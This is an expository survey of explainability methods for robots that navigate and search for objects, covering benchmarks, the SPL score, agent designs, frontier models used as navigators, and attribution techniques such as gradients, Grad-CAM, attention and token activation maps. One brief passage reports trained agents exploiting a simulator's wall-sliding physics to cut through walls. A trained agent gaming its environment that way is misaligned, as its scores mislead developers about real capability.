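# Explaining the decisions of robots that navigate and search for objects

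## Robots that navigate and search, and what it is to explain them

Explainable AI is the study of how people can find out why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. One branch deals with robots that navigate buildings and search them for objects. Large neural networks increasingly control these robots, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its millions or billions of learned numbers. An engineer can see that a robot turned left at a doorway and whether it later reached its destination, but needs separate methods to find out why it turned left.

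Researchers call the robot an agent, whether it is real or simulated. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots in simulated houses. An agent observes and acts, and its actions change what it observes next. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the function that turns the goal, the current observation and the agent's memory into an action.

Suppose someone switches on a household robot in the hallway of an unfamiliar house and tells it to find the fridge. The robot has a forward-facing camera but no floor plan. If it moves a quarter of a metre at a time, a 10 m route takes forty forward moves plus turns, and someone might reasonably ask why it made any one of them.

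### One step of the search

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) trained one of the simplest agents that can navigate and search for objects, and its design makes a single step easy to follow.

The step begins with a camera image, for example of a carpeted corridor ahead and a doorway on the left with tiled floor behind it. An image encoder, in this case a convolutional network, reduces the image to a list of numbers. The goal, "fridge", is represented by a second list, which the network learned during training. Both lists go into a recurrent memory, which keeps its state from one step to the next. Dwivedi and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 512 numbers in its state. The GRU combines the new input with the old state, and a final layer converts the resulting 512 numbers into a probability for each action, perhaps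 0.6 for turning left, 0.3 for going forward and the remainder divided among the other actions. The robot turns left by 30 degrees, the camera captures a new image, and the next step begins. In a similar agent from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021), the inputs are 512 numbers for the image, 32 for the goal and 32 for the previous action.

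This mechanism contains no explicit rule that fridges are in kitchens. Developers train such agents by rewarding good outcomes or by having them imitate demonstrations, and neither method specifies which cues the agent should use. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their agents for 300 million steps. If an agent has learned the link between fridges and kitchens during training, that link is stored somewhere in its weights, which may also contain a rule about tiled floors.

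### Three tasks and one score

The fridge search is a case of object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), the task of finding an instance of a named object category in an unfamiliar building. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave "refrigerator" as their first example of such a goal in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, and noted that the agent needs to know both what a fridge looks like and where one may be found. Knowledge of where to find one is a semantic prior, a regularity that also holds outside training.

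In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) then defined what counts as finding an object. The agent must issue a stop action at a position its body can occupy, within about 1 m of the object's surface. The object must also be in the camera's view or, in a more lenient version, come into view if the camera turns on the spot. If the target is a fridge, any fridge in the house counts. A robot that rolls past the fridge without stopping fails, because nothing in its behaviour shows that it recognised the fridge. In their 2020 challenge, the agent had six actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down by 30 degrees, and stop.

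The lists of target objects are short. The yearly Habitat challenge, run in the simulator of the same name, went from 21 categories in 2021 to six in 2022, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). In a common benchmark built on HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings, the targets are a couch, bed, chair, toilet, plant and TV, according to *Uni-NaVid* (2024). A fridge is on neither that list nor the 21-category list of the 2020 challenge, though Batra and colleagues suggested it as a target for another set of scanned homes. Many published ObjectNav results therefore concern objects such as beds and sofas, and the fridge example has to stand in for them.

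In point-goal navigation (PointNav), the agent does not have to search for an object. It receives the goal's coordinates relative to its start, for instance 5 m ahead and 2 m to the right, and has to get there by moving forward, turning and stopping. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) counts a stop as successful if it is within 0.2 m of the goal. Because the robot does not need to know what a fridge or any other object is, PointNav is a useful comparison for researchers studying how having an object as the goal changes the task.

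In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent follows a route described in ordinary language, such as "go down the hall, take the second door on the left and stop at the fridge." Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) collected 21,567 such instructions, averaging 29 words, in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Their agent moved between fixed viewpoints, taking four to six steps per route. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, moved the task into continuous space, with four actions (forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 15 degrees, stop). The average route took about 56 actions, which leaves roughly ten times as many decisions to explain.

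The usual score is success weighted by path length, or SPL, which the 2018 working group of Anderson and colleagues proposed. Each test episode first gets a score of its own,

$$\mathrm{score} = S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(p,\,\ell)}$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all the test episodes. Suppose the shortest route from the hallway to the fridge measures 6 m, and the robot walks 10 m because it looks into a bedroom first. It stops at the fridge, so S = 1 and the episode scores 6/10 = 0.6.

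If the robot had stopped just outside the permitted distance, it would have scored 0, the same as a robot that never left the hallway. Batra and colleagues list this among the known faults of the measure. Another is that turning on the spot does not lower the score. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it can mean that half the searches succeed by the shortest route and the rest fail, or that all of them succeed by routes twice as long as necessary.

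SPL also doesn't measure how the agent got its result, so the score alone can't reveal a policy that relies on a quirk of the simulator. In older simulators, an agent that bumped into a wall slid along it, as characters do in video games. Batra and colleagues report an earlier finding that trained agents exploited this to take paths that in effect cut through walls. A real robot's bump sensor forces it to stop, so these policies fail badly.

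### Three kinds of agent

What an investigator can look at depends on how the designers put the agent together.

The GRU agent in the hallway is trained end to end, as one network that takes in camera images and outputs actions. The best-known PointNav example of this kind is *DD-PPO* (2019), which has an image encoder, a two-layer recurrent memory and an action layer, and was trained on 2.5 billion frames. Anyone who has such an agent can read every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

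A modular system has an explicit map and a planner. The mapping part estimates the robot's position and adds walls and free floor to the map as the robot moves, a process called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Another part selects which edge of the explored area to visit next, and the planner computes the path. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites VLFM, a system that ranks these edges, or frontiers, using a map of values grounded in language. If the robot is looking for a fridge, a doorway with tiles behind it might score 0.7 and the bedroom door 0.2, and a person can read both scores off the map.

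The third kind is built around a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text together. Some teams train the VLM further on navigation data until it outputs movements directly, as in *Uni-NaVid*. Others leave the VLM unchanged and build a fixed procedure around it for describing the scene, updating a plan and picking a direction. In the least constrained design, the VLM has a few tools and decides when to look, move and stop, which Zhou and colleagues call agentic control.

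These categories overlap. In DualVLN, a slow VLM picks a target point in the camera image about twice a second, and a fast network updates the robot's steering towards it thirty times a second. An investigator can inspect the point that passes between them, as in a modular system, but the networks on either side are as opaque as the GRU.

### Fourteen vendor-supplied models as navigators

Zhou and colleagues tested an extreme version of the loosest arrangement. They gave fourteen unmodified frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen family two navigation tools. One returns a single colour image from a forward-facing camera, and the other carries out a list of small movements. The models got no map, depth or position data, and no signal when the robot hit something. For object search, the written instructions named the target and told the model to head where the target was most likely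 to be, so they supplied part of the semantic prior.

On a hundred episodes from each of three ObjectNav benchmarks, the best success rates were 81%, 91% (both GPT-6 Astra) and 69% (Claude Opus 5.5). The strongest navigation-trained policy among the published systems listed scored 79.1%, 83.0% and 58.9%. In VLN, where the agent has to stop within 3 m of the end of the route, the fourteen models' success rates ranged from 38% to 83% on the main benchmark, and a human tester scored 94%.

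The ObjectNav comparison may overstate the general-purpose models' lead over purpose-built policies. The study accepts a stop within 1 m of an approved viewing position, whereas the original evaluation software required 0.1 m. On the first benchmark, a human volunteer succeeded in 85% of episodes under the looser rule and 43% under the stricter one. The published systems also ran under their own settings on the full test sets, and Zhou and colleagues cannot rule out that the vendors trained on these benchmarks. Still, general-purpose models with hardly any equipment can search a house, so anyone explaining such searches has to take them into account.

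Readable structure can also make a strong model perform worse. The researchers put some of the same models into two older fixed procedures, in which a separate network proposes places to walk to and the VLM picks one. GPT-5.5 improved from 46% to 49% in one procedure and 54% in the other, but Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 82% to 65% and 69%. If that pattern holds, developers with strong models have a reason to abandon the stages that an outsider could inspect.

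The study does not discuss access to the models' internals, but this access affects which explanation methods are possible. If a vendor sells only a model's outputs, an outside researcher cannot compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would shift the choice of action. Many attribution methods need these gradients. The researcher also cannot train a probe (a small model that reads a concept, such as distance to the target, from internal activity) or switch off part of the network to see what it was for.

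Researchers can still intervene from outside by repainting the simulated kitchen, covering the fridge in the image or rewording the goal, then running the search again and comparing the results. Claude Opus 5.5 cost on average $0.21 per VLN episode, so a hundred searches in the original houses and a hundred in repainted ones would cost about $42. Over three identical runs of the same hundred VLN episodes, the success rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.7 for GPT-6 Astra, so a drop of a few points after repainting would mean little without repeated runs.

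An outsider can also use the text the model writes, but there is little of it. In VLN, the visible output of each call was one sentence and a tool command, 5 to 24 tokens (word fragments) in total, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 8 tokens of reasoning per call. This text also may not reflect what drove the choice.

The failure analysis by Zhou and colleagues has these limits. They had Claude Opus 5.5 review logs and camera frames from 63 object searches it had failed, without an independent human check. In 39 searches, the target was in view but the stop still did not count. Another 16 searches were unfinished, and five ended at the wrong object. The categories describe how each search ended but do not explain what inside the model led to that outcome.

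A researcher who wants to examine a model's internals can switch to one with downloadable weights, but in this study that would mean examining a much weaker navigator. Qwen3.8-27B, the one model that the study labels as open-weight in its cost accounts, reached 45% in VLN, against 83% for Claude Fable 5.1.

### What counts as an explanation

Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers and found that authors used "transparency", "expressivity", "predictability" and several other words for much the same thing. They define an agent as explainable if it provides information about its inner workings from which an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. This definition is a good start, but it doesn't specify how much behaviour the explanation covers, where the information comes from or who the observer is.

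Explanations differ in how much behaviour they cover. Someone may ask why the robot turned left at a particular doorway, or how it searches in general, such as whether it heads for kitchens, tiled floors or anything white. The two questions can have different answers. The robot may have turned left because it saw part of a fridge door through the gap, while across a thousand houses it mostly follows wall colour. Following wall colour would be a shortcut, a rule that works in the training homes but fails when the paint changes, and a developer who examined only the left turn would wrongly judge the agent sound.

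A common way to explain a whole policy is to average explanations of single cases. Dwivedi and colleagues scored how much each memory unit contributed to decoding a concept, such as whether the target is visible, in each test example, then averaged the magnitude of the scores over all examples. Such an average can hide a unit that matters a great deal in a few houses and not at all elsewhere.

The source of the information matters because it determines how the explanation can go wrong. With the map-based robot, the developer can read the explanation from the design: the tiled doorway scored 0.7, the bedroom scored 0.2, and the planner chose the higher score. This explanation is true by construction, since the planner compared those scores, but it doesn't explain the scores themselves. If a VLM produced the 0.7, that score needs its own explanation. The GRU robot has no comparable scores to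 read, so the developer has to compute an explanation afterwards, for example by attribution, which scores each part of the image by how much the turn depended on it. This separate calculation has its own assumptions and can be wrong even when the robot works perfectly well. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what actually drove the policy.

Wallkötter and colleagues cite a division of observers into regular users, expert users and external entities. The developer of the fridge robot is an expert user. She wants to know whether wall colour affected the action probabilities, because she can retrain the network if it did. She can work with a table of scores for 512 memory units. A visitor standing in the hallway wants to know where the robot is heading and whether to step aside. For the visitor, a spoken sentence or a turn of the robot's camera towards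 the kitchen door is enough, even if the developer could learn nothing from it about the weights. An insurer who asks a week later why the robot drove into a glass door needs a record saved at the time.

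## Why a robot's action is harder to explain than a classifier's label

An image classifier receives one picture and returns one label, such as "cat". Researchers developed most of the standard explanation methods on such classifiers, and a developer who wants to know why the fridge robot turned left will probably try one of these methods first. The argument that they are not enough for robots has five premises, some stronger than others.

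### "Move forward" names nothing in the picture

When a classifier outputs "cat", an explanation can highlight pixels in the image, and anyone can check whether they are on the cat. A robot action such as "move forward" doesn't name an object, so there is no obvious region to highlight.

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, found this problem in robots that follow written routes. They used token activation maps (TAM), which link each word a VLM produces to parts of the image. For "screen", "stairs" and "door", the maps highlighted the right objects. For "move forward", the activation was scattered across the scene and hard to interpret. The researchers compared example images but did not quantify the difference.

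TAM itself may be at fault, since its designers built it for words that describe images. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to the same actions chosen by one policy, NaVILA. On one benchmark, TAM's precision in highlighting things relevant to the instruction was 7%, compared with 36% for an older method, Grad-CAM, and 44% for the paper's own method. Makowski and colleagues also blurred patches of the image and measured how far the planned movement shifted. For a policy called CorrectNav, 66% of the most sensitive 1% of pixels lay in regions that people had marked as important for the next action.

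An action usually has visible evidence, even if its name doesn't identify it, but someone has to decide what that evidence is. Makowski and colleagues had to mark it by hand at 200 decision points, whereas an annotator given the label "cat" already knows what to outline. If the robot is rolling down an empty corridor, it may be going forward simply because nothing is in the way. In that case, a map that highlights the whole floor could be correct.

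### The evidence comes from different moments

A classifier's evidence is all in one image. Yao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to walk past a pool table and then stop in front of a television. When the robot stops, the television may no longer be in view, so the evidence for stopping is in an earlier image. Other earlier images show the pool table, which belongs to a part of the instruction the robot has finished. An explanation that uses only the current image can miss the television, and one that weights all the images equally can highlight the pool table.

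The researchers then measured whether explanations change between stages of the same route. They compared the heatmaps, where 100% similarity means an identical pattern, and how each explanation divided its weight among the words of the instruction, where a divergence of 0 means an identical division. With TAM, the heatmaps were 96.8% similar and the divergence was 0.02. With their own method, the similarity was 57.4% and the divergence was 0.33.

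A map that hardly changes could mean that the method is bad, or that the policy really does ignore which stage it is in. For TAM, a third measurement points to the method. The strongest 10% of its values held only 13.5% of the total weight, and in a completely flat map they would hold 10%. Two nearly flat maps will always look alike, whatever the policy is doing. (The figure for the new method was 43.4%.)

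The new method uses an estimate of the current stage to reweight the evidence, so the reweighting itself could cause some of the change between stages. But in the settings used, it can remove at most 30% of any word's contribution to the map, which is too little to explain a fall from 96.8% to 57.4%. Masking the regions that the new method highlighted also reduced the probability of the chosen action more than masking TAM's regions did. After subtracting the effect of random masks, the new method scored 0.32 and TAM 0.15 on one benchmark, but the gap was smaller on the other, at 0.28 and 0.23.

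A policy could still partly ignore the stage. Testing for this requires changing the instruction and checking whether the action changes. Makowski and colleagues did this by replacing growing portions of the instruction with antonyms, starting from the beginning. For CorrectNav and another policy, DualVLN, later decisions stayed stable until the changes reached later parts of the instruction, as expected if a policy tracks its position in the text.

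NaVILA's actions depended on the words of its instructions mainly early in the route, and comparatively little later. The researchers caution that this doesn't show it ignores the later text. In a separate test, they deleted groups of one, three or five words, and NaVILA's planned movement stayed the same in under 3% of cases, compared with 48% for the AwareVLN policy. So NaVILA reacts to its instructions, but often to words outside the part that people had marked as relevant.

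This matters for Yao and colleagues because NaVILA is the policy in their main comparison. They also describe a failed route on which the robot went straight on when it should have turned right into a living room. Their map was still concentrated on "kitchen", a word from the previous clause. They took this as a sign that the policy had not moved on to the next clause, which is plausible. But when TAM's map stays unchanged, they blame the method, and a map alone isn't enough to determine whether the policy or the method is at fault.

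### Each action changes what the agent sees next

A robot's action affects what it sees next, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. If a robot searching for a fridge turns right instead of left, its next image may show a bedroom. It might correct the mistake by turning round, or it might search upstairs for the next five minutes. We therefore can't judge how much a change in one action will affect the search from the size of the change alone.

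Makowski and colleagues tested this by corrupting visual memory, the set of past images that a VLN policy receives along with the current one. They blurred a growing share of these images, starting with the oldest. In an open-loop test, they kept each policy on the correct route and measured how much the blur changed its next planned movements. In a closed-loop test, they let the policy move by itself and counted how often it succeeded. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

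| Policy | No blur | 30% blurred | 50% blurred | 70% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 30.6 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 32.8 | 14.2 |

AwareVLN had low sensitivity to the blur in the open-loop test, but it lost 42.5 percentage points in the closed-loop test, more than any other policy. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a policy hardly needs its memory. CorrectNav's actions changed substantially under blur, especially late in the route, yet it lost only about 20 points. The researchers found no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success. They think success depends on how well a policy can recover by using its other inputs.

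The contrast between AwareVLN and CorrectNav is less reliable because CorrectNav plans three or four steps at a time and AwareVLN one to three. The researchers warn against comparing open-loop scores between policies with different planning lengths. NaVILA is the fairer comparison because it plans over the same length as AwareVLN. AwareVLN was less sensitive than NaVILA, but both lost a little over 70% of their original success rate at 90% blur. Low sensitivity therefore didn't prevent AwareVLN's loss, though it doesn't seem to have increased it either.

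The percentages are consistent with a test of 134 episodes, few enough that chance can easily move a result by four points. That is probably why some policies appear to do better at 50% blur than at 30%. All four policies held up fairly well until about half of the memory was blurred, so much of the older evidence must be redundant, at least for finishing the route.

Some evidence suggests that single-step tests can sometimes predict success. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm and measured what share of the most influential image regions lay on irrelevant things such as wall colours and reflections. The higher this share, the less often the arm succeeded. The correlation was −0.77 across 41 tasks and five random seeds, which is strong for a measure taken without letting the arm act, though it was the best result among the five cut-offs they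 tried. Task familiarity may also explain part of the correlation, because the tasks ranged from familiar to entirely new, and an unfamiliar task could plausibly both lower the success rate and shift the attribution to the background.

Results from driving also suggest that the choice of single-step test matters. These tests measure performance rather than explain decisions, but the same gap between one step and a whole trip applies to them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found that a planner's distance from the recorded human path did not predict its closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36 across seven systems, p = 0.43). A score that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress predicted it much better (0.90 across eight systems). Even so, SafeDrive came third on that score but fifth in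 closed-loop driving, because its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly.

The premise therefore needs narrower wording. We can't tell from how strongly an agent reacts to a changed input whether it will reach its goal. A single-step measure may work better if it also takes into account whether the agent reacted to something relevant, or what the action would lead to. The positive results so far come from a robot arm and cars, and may not apply to searching a house.

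### Several actions can be equally good

A photograph of a cat normally has one correct label, so a developer can at least ask what in the picture makes that label right. But if a table stands between a robot and the fridge, and the way round it is equally long on both sides, turning left and turning right are both correct, and nothing in the room makes one better than the other.

This causes practical problems for the methods. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), notes that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives because they treat the expert's choice as the only correct answer. The blurring method of Zhang and colleagues measures how much the action changes when part of the image is blurred. They acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the method assumes there is essentially one sensible action. At the table, blurring a lamp might be enough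 to make the robot go right instead of left. The lamp would then get a high score, although it only broke a tie and the robot would have reached the fridge either way.

People sometimes go further and conclude that an action has no single correct reason. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers trained 100 small neural networks to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi world, changing only the random starting point for training. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The researchers used software that checks every situation a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically.

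They then ranked the ten inputs by importance for each of the 82 networks. The rankings differed, with fuel second in some networks and the taxi's horizontal position second in others. They conclude that explanations are "underdetermined" when policies behave the same, meaning that several explanations fit the behaviour equally well. The differences are not dramatic, at least among the 21 networks whose rankings they print, which all have the same input first and the same one fifth.

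But the 82 networks in this experiment took the same actions for different reasons, which is a separate issue from ties. This also happens with classifiers, where researchers first described it. Nor does the experiment show that any one network lacks a reason. When the taxi had to complete seven jobs instead of five, two of five networks that had previously behaved identically never managed it, one managed it 18% of the time, one 94% and one always. They must have differed internally all along. Gross and colleagues didn't test whether the importance rankings could have predicted which networks would fail, the question of most interest to anyone who wants to use such rankings.

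Explaining why a network turned left is different from explaining why left was the right choice. If turning right was just as good, there may be no reason to prefer left, but there is still an explanation for the network's choice, even if it is only that the network gave left a probability of 0.41 and right 0.40. The developer can't check that choice against a single correct action, as they could check a classifier's output against a correct label.

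### "The decision" can be a step, a subgoal or a route

Someone who asks the fridge robot "Why did you turn left?" might be asking about the 30-degree turn, the choice of doorway, or its whole approach to searching the house.

An explanation of the single turn could be that left had a probability of 0.6, which drops to 0.3 if someone blurs the tiles behind the doorway. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) gives two ways for a robot to explain a single move on its way to a table. The robot can give the move's Q-value, which is a learned estimate of future reward, or the probability that the move will lead to the table. The probability is easier for a visitor to understand, but even for one move it depends on everything the robot will do afterwards.

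The robot's aim at the doorway would be to look into a room that might be the kitchen. Some recent systems write down such aims. The agent in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026) keeps a record of its current objective, the visual cues to watch for, an open question about the route, and whether the subgoal is active, achieved or contradicted. This is close to the explanation a person would want, but the subgoal guides only the VLM that reviews and revises proposed actions. The policy that proposes them receives just the final destination, so the written subgoal may be only part of the reason for a given turn.

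At the level of the route, the answer might be that the robot had already searched the bedrooms and only the left side remained. Korpan and Epstein's *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* explains a planned path by comparing the robot's view of it with a person's, so a good answer may have to mention the route the person would have taken. A robot can also describe its route without explaining it. The robot in *Verbalization* (2016) can recount its path at several levels of detail, for example "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left", which is accurate but gives no reason for the turn.

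The level of explanation matters most when something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined 18 failed VLN episodes and found that only five came within 3 m of the goal, so most of the failures came from taking the wrong route rather than stopping at the wrong moment. In 14 of the 18, the correct option was in view. In one episode, the instruction mentioned "the leftmost door", and the model chose an open door in the centre of its first view, although its scan of the room also showed an open doorway on another wall. A heatmap explaining the next forward step might well highlight the centre door. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model made its mistake when it matched the phrase to a door.

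The person asking can make the question less vague by specifying whether she means the single step, the route or the subgoal. This works for the step and the route, since both can be observed. It works less well for the subgoal, because an end-to-end network outputs one small movement after another, and nothing in its design guarantees that it has an aim such as "check the kitchen". If a developer asks for a subgoal and the explanation method always returns one, she may get a subgoal that the network never had.

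### Text generators and modular robots

Most of these difficulties also arise with language models. Gross and colleagues point out that generating text is a sequence of actions, each producing a word or word fragment, and that classification is the special case with only one step. Like many robot actions, the word "however" in a chatbot's answer refers to nothing visible. The evidence for choosing it is spread over a long context, many different sentences would have been equally good, and someone can ask about a word, a sentence or the whole answer. NaVILA and CorrectNav are themselves VLMs that generate their actions as text. The relevant contrast is therefore between a single output and a long series of outputs, and researchers who explain robots can borrow from work on language models.

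The strongest reason a robot's action is harder to explain than a classifier's label is that the action changes what the robot observes later. When a robot turns left, its next input is a picture from wherever it ended up, which depends on the house, the floor and how precisely the motors turned. A text generator's next input is the old text plus the word it picked, so a researcher can reconstruct it exactly. A researcher studying a robot in a simulator can go back and try the other turn, but in a real house she would have to put everything back in place, and the second run would still differ slightly.

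Modular robots avoid some of the other problems. If a planner has picked the tiled doorway as its target, "move forward" just means that the doorway is straight ahead, and the subgoal can be read directly. *WHY* (2017) explains single actions of a robot whose controller adds up scores from separate modules, called advisors. Each advisor rates every possible action from 0 to 10. In one worked example, two advisors gave the winning action the same rating, but relative to each advisor's ratings of the other actions, one's support for it was about twice as strong (1.49 against 0.71). The explanation can therefore name the advisor that supported the action more strongly, without a heatmap.

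An explicit middle stage also helps locate where a failure began. *Action QFormer* (2026) tested ObjectNav agents that produce a short instruction for themselves and then turn it into movement. The baseline system, trained in simulation, often became unstable at the instruction stage in real scenes, and the errors appeared to carry over into its actions. To check this, the researchers reran the same scenarios and supplied the instructions themselves, which is only possible when a system has an instruction stage.

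In a modular system, later steps still depend on earlier ones. A wrong entry in the map sends the robot into the wrong room, where everything it sees next is different. Modularity can also reduce performance, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in the fixed procedures that Zhou and colleagues tried. A developer who doesn't use modular stages has to get explanations from the network itself.

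## Attribution: which parts of the input an action depends on

Attribution methods can score pixels or patches of a camera image, words of the instruction, or obstacles on a map by how much the chosen action depended on them. When the fridge robot turns left at the doorway, the highest scores might fall on the tiled floor, the painted wall beside the door, or the edge of a fridge, and a developer would draw different conclusions from each.

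"Depended on" can mean several things, and researchers have defined it with different formulas. Two methods can therefore give different attribution maps for the same left turn even if neither contains a mistake.

### Gradients

The simplest approach is to calculate how much an action's score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for agents that play Atari games. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a when the screen shows s. This is a complicated function, but close to the current screen s₀ a straight line approximates it well:

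$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top}s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Here s is the list of pixel values, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, which has one number per pixel. The saliency map is w drawn as an image. For a navigation policy, the developer would replace Q with the action's probability. In Ms. Pac-Man, the map showed a vague region around the player, and Li and colleagues could not tell from it which object had made the agent go right.

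A gradient can also miss an input that the action depends on. Suppose we gradually sharpen the kitchen tiles in an image, starting from fully blurred, and the score for turning left rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point, then stays there. The gradient at the sharp image is zero because blurring the tiles slightly would not change the score, even though the robot would not have turned left if they had been fully blurred.

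Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient over the whole fade. In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1, and the tiles get full credit for the rise from 0 to 1. Makowski and colleagues applied the method to VLN policies in this form:

$$\hat{E}^{n} = \tilde{E} + \frac{n}{N}\,(E-\tilde{E}), \qquad S(i) \approx (e_i-\tilde{e}_i)\odot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\hat{E}^{n})}{\partial e_i}$$

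E is the set of embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the network converts image patches and words, and Ẽ is the set of embeddings of a corrupted input. N is the number of steps between the two. eᵢ is the embedding of patch or word i, ẽᵢ is its corrupted version, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. F is the average log-probability that the model gives to the action text it produced. Adding up the entries of S(i) gives one score for the patch.

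The scores depend on the choice of corrupted input, since they explain the difference between that input and the real one. Makowski and colleagues also got more diffuse maps from integrated gradients than from blurring parts of the image. They suspect that the gradient fades as it propagates back from the output through the whole VLM to the pixels.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It suits agents with a convolutional image encoder, such as the GRU agent in the hallway. The last convolutional layer of such an encoder holds a stack of coarse grids, called channels, and each channel responds to some kind of pattern. The formulas are

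$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial A^{k}_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^{k}_{uv}\Big)$$

where y_a is the score of action a before the network converts scores to probabilities, Aᵏ_uv is the value of channel k in grid cell (u, v), and Z is the number of cells. The weight α_k measures how much a general rise in channel k would help the action. If a channel that responds to tiles has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in the lower left cell, it adds 2 to that cell of the map L. The maximum removes cells that count against the action. Because the grid is coarse, Grad-CAM maps tend to cover broad areas, as Yao and colleagues noticed on their navigation routes.

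### Attention

Many networks contain numbers that already look like an explanation. An attention layer computes a weight for each location in the image and passes on a weighted sum of what it finds there. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent around such a layer:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l q_l K_{ijl}\big)}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp\big(\sum_l q_l K_{i'j'l}\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{answer}_c = \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}V_{ijc}$$

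The agent's memory produces the query q, a list of numbers. Each location (i, j) has a key K, which the layer compares with the query, and a value V, which is the content the layer passes on. The subscripts l and c index the entries in these lists. The weights A add up to 1, and a location whose weight is close to 0 contributes almost nothing to the answer.

The part of this agent that chooses actions receives the image only through the answers, so the attention shown in the map helps determine what information it gets. The researchers tested the map by pasting a fish into the game Seaquest at a place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. However, they write that the maps may not fully explain the agent's behaviour. One reason is that earlier layers have already mixed each location with its neighbours and with previous frames, so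 a high weight can reflect something just outside the highlighted spot.

Mayo, Hazan and Tal (2021), in *Visual Navigation with Spatial Attention*, built attention into an ObjectNav agent. It combines three maps, one based on the target's name, one on the previous action and one on the memory of earlier images. For the target map, the agent compares each part of the image with the name:

$$\phi(i,j)=\cos\big(W_v v_{ij},\,W_g u\big), \qquad p(i,j)=\frac{e^{\phi(i,j)}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{\phi(i',j')}}$$

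The image encoder describes region (i, j) with a list of numbers, v_ij, and u is a standard list of numbers for the word, such as "toaster". The learned matrices W_v and W_g convert v_ij and u to lists with the same number of entries, so the agent can compare them using the cosine of the angle between them. The agent then multiplies each region's description by its weight in the combined map and feeds the result to the policy.

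In the main example, the agent starts at the far end of a kitchen and has to find a toaster. At step 1, its attention is on the refrigerator. It walks towards the refrigerator and turns right at step 16. When the toaster comes into view at step 22, the agent's attention moves to it, and the agent stops beside it at step 29. The agent seems to be using a semantic prior that toasters are often near refrigerators. But this is only one route, and confirming the explanation would require covering the refrigerator and checking whether the agent still walks that way.

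The formula also limits how selective the target map can be. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. A region unrelated to the toaster therefore still contributes a fair amount. Combining the three maps may sharpen the contrast.

There is much less reason to trust the attention of a VLM that wasn't designed with a bottleneck. Each of its many layers has several sets of attention weights, called heads, and information can reach the output by many routes, so a patch can have a high weight and no effect on the action. One remedy is to multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the action's score would change if the weight changed. For example, a lamp with a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of 0 gets a product of 0, while tiles with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 2 get 0.2. Yao and colleagues start from this product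 in their method.

### Token activation maps

A VLM that writes out its actions as text allows another calculation. Its output layer holds a list of numbers for every word it can produce, and the model picks words whose lists match its current internal state. A token activation map (TAM) applies the same comparison to the internal states at the input positions:

$$\Gamma_j = \max(0,\ H\,w_{y_j})$$

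Each row of H holds the model's internal state at one image patch or word of the input. y_j is the j-th word of the output, and w_{y_j} is that word's list of weights in the output layer. A patch scores highly if its internal state alone would make that word more likely. TAM then subtracts the part of the map already accounted for by the preceding words, so that the map for "forward" does not just repeat the map for "move". Makowski and colleagues averaged the corrected maps over all the words of the action.

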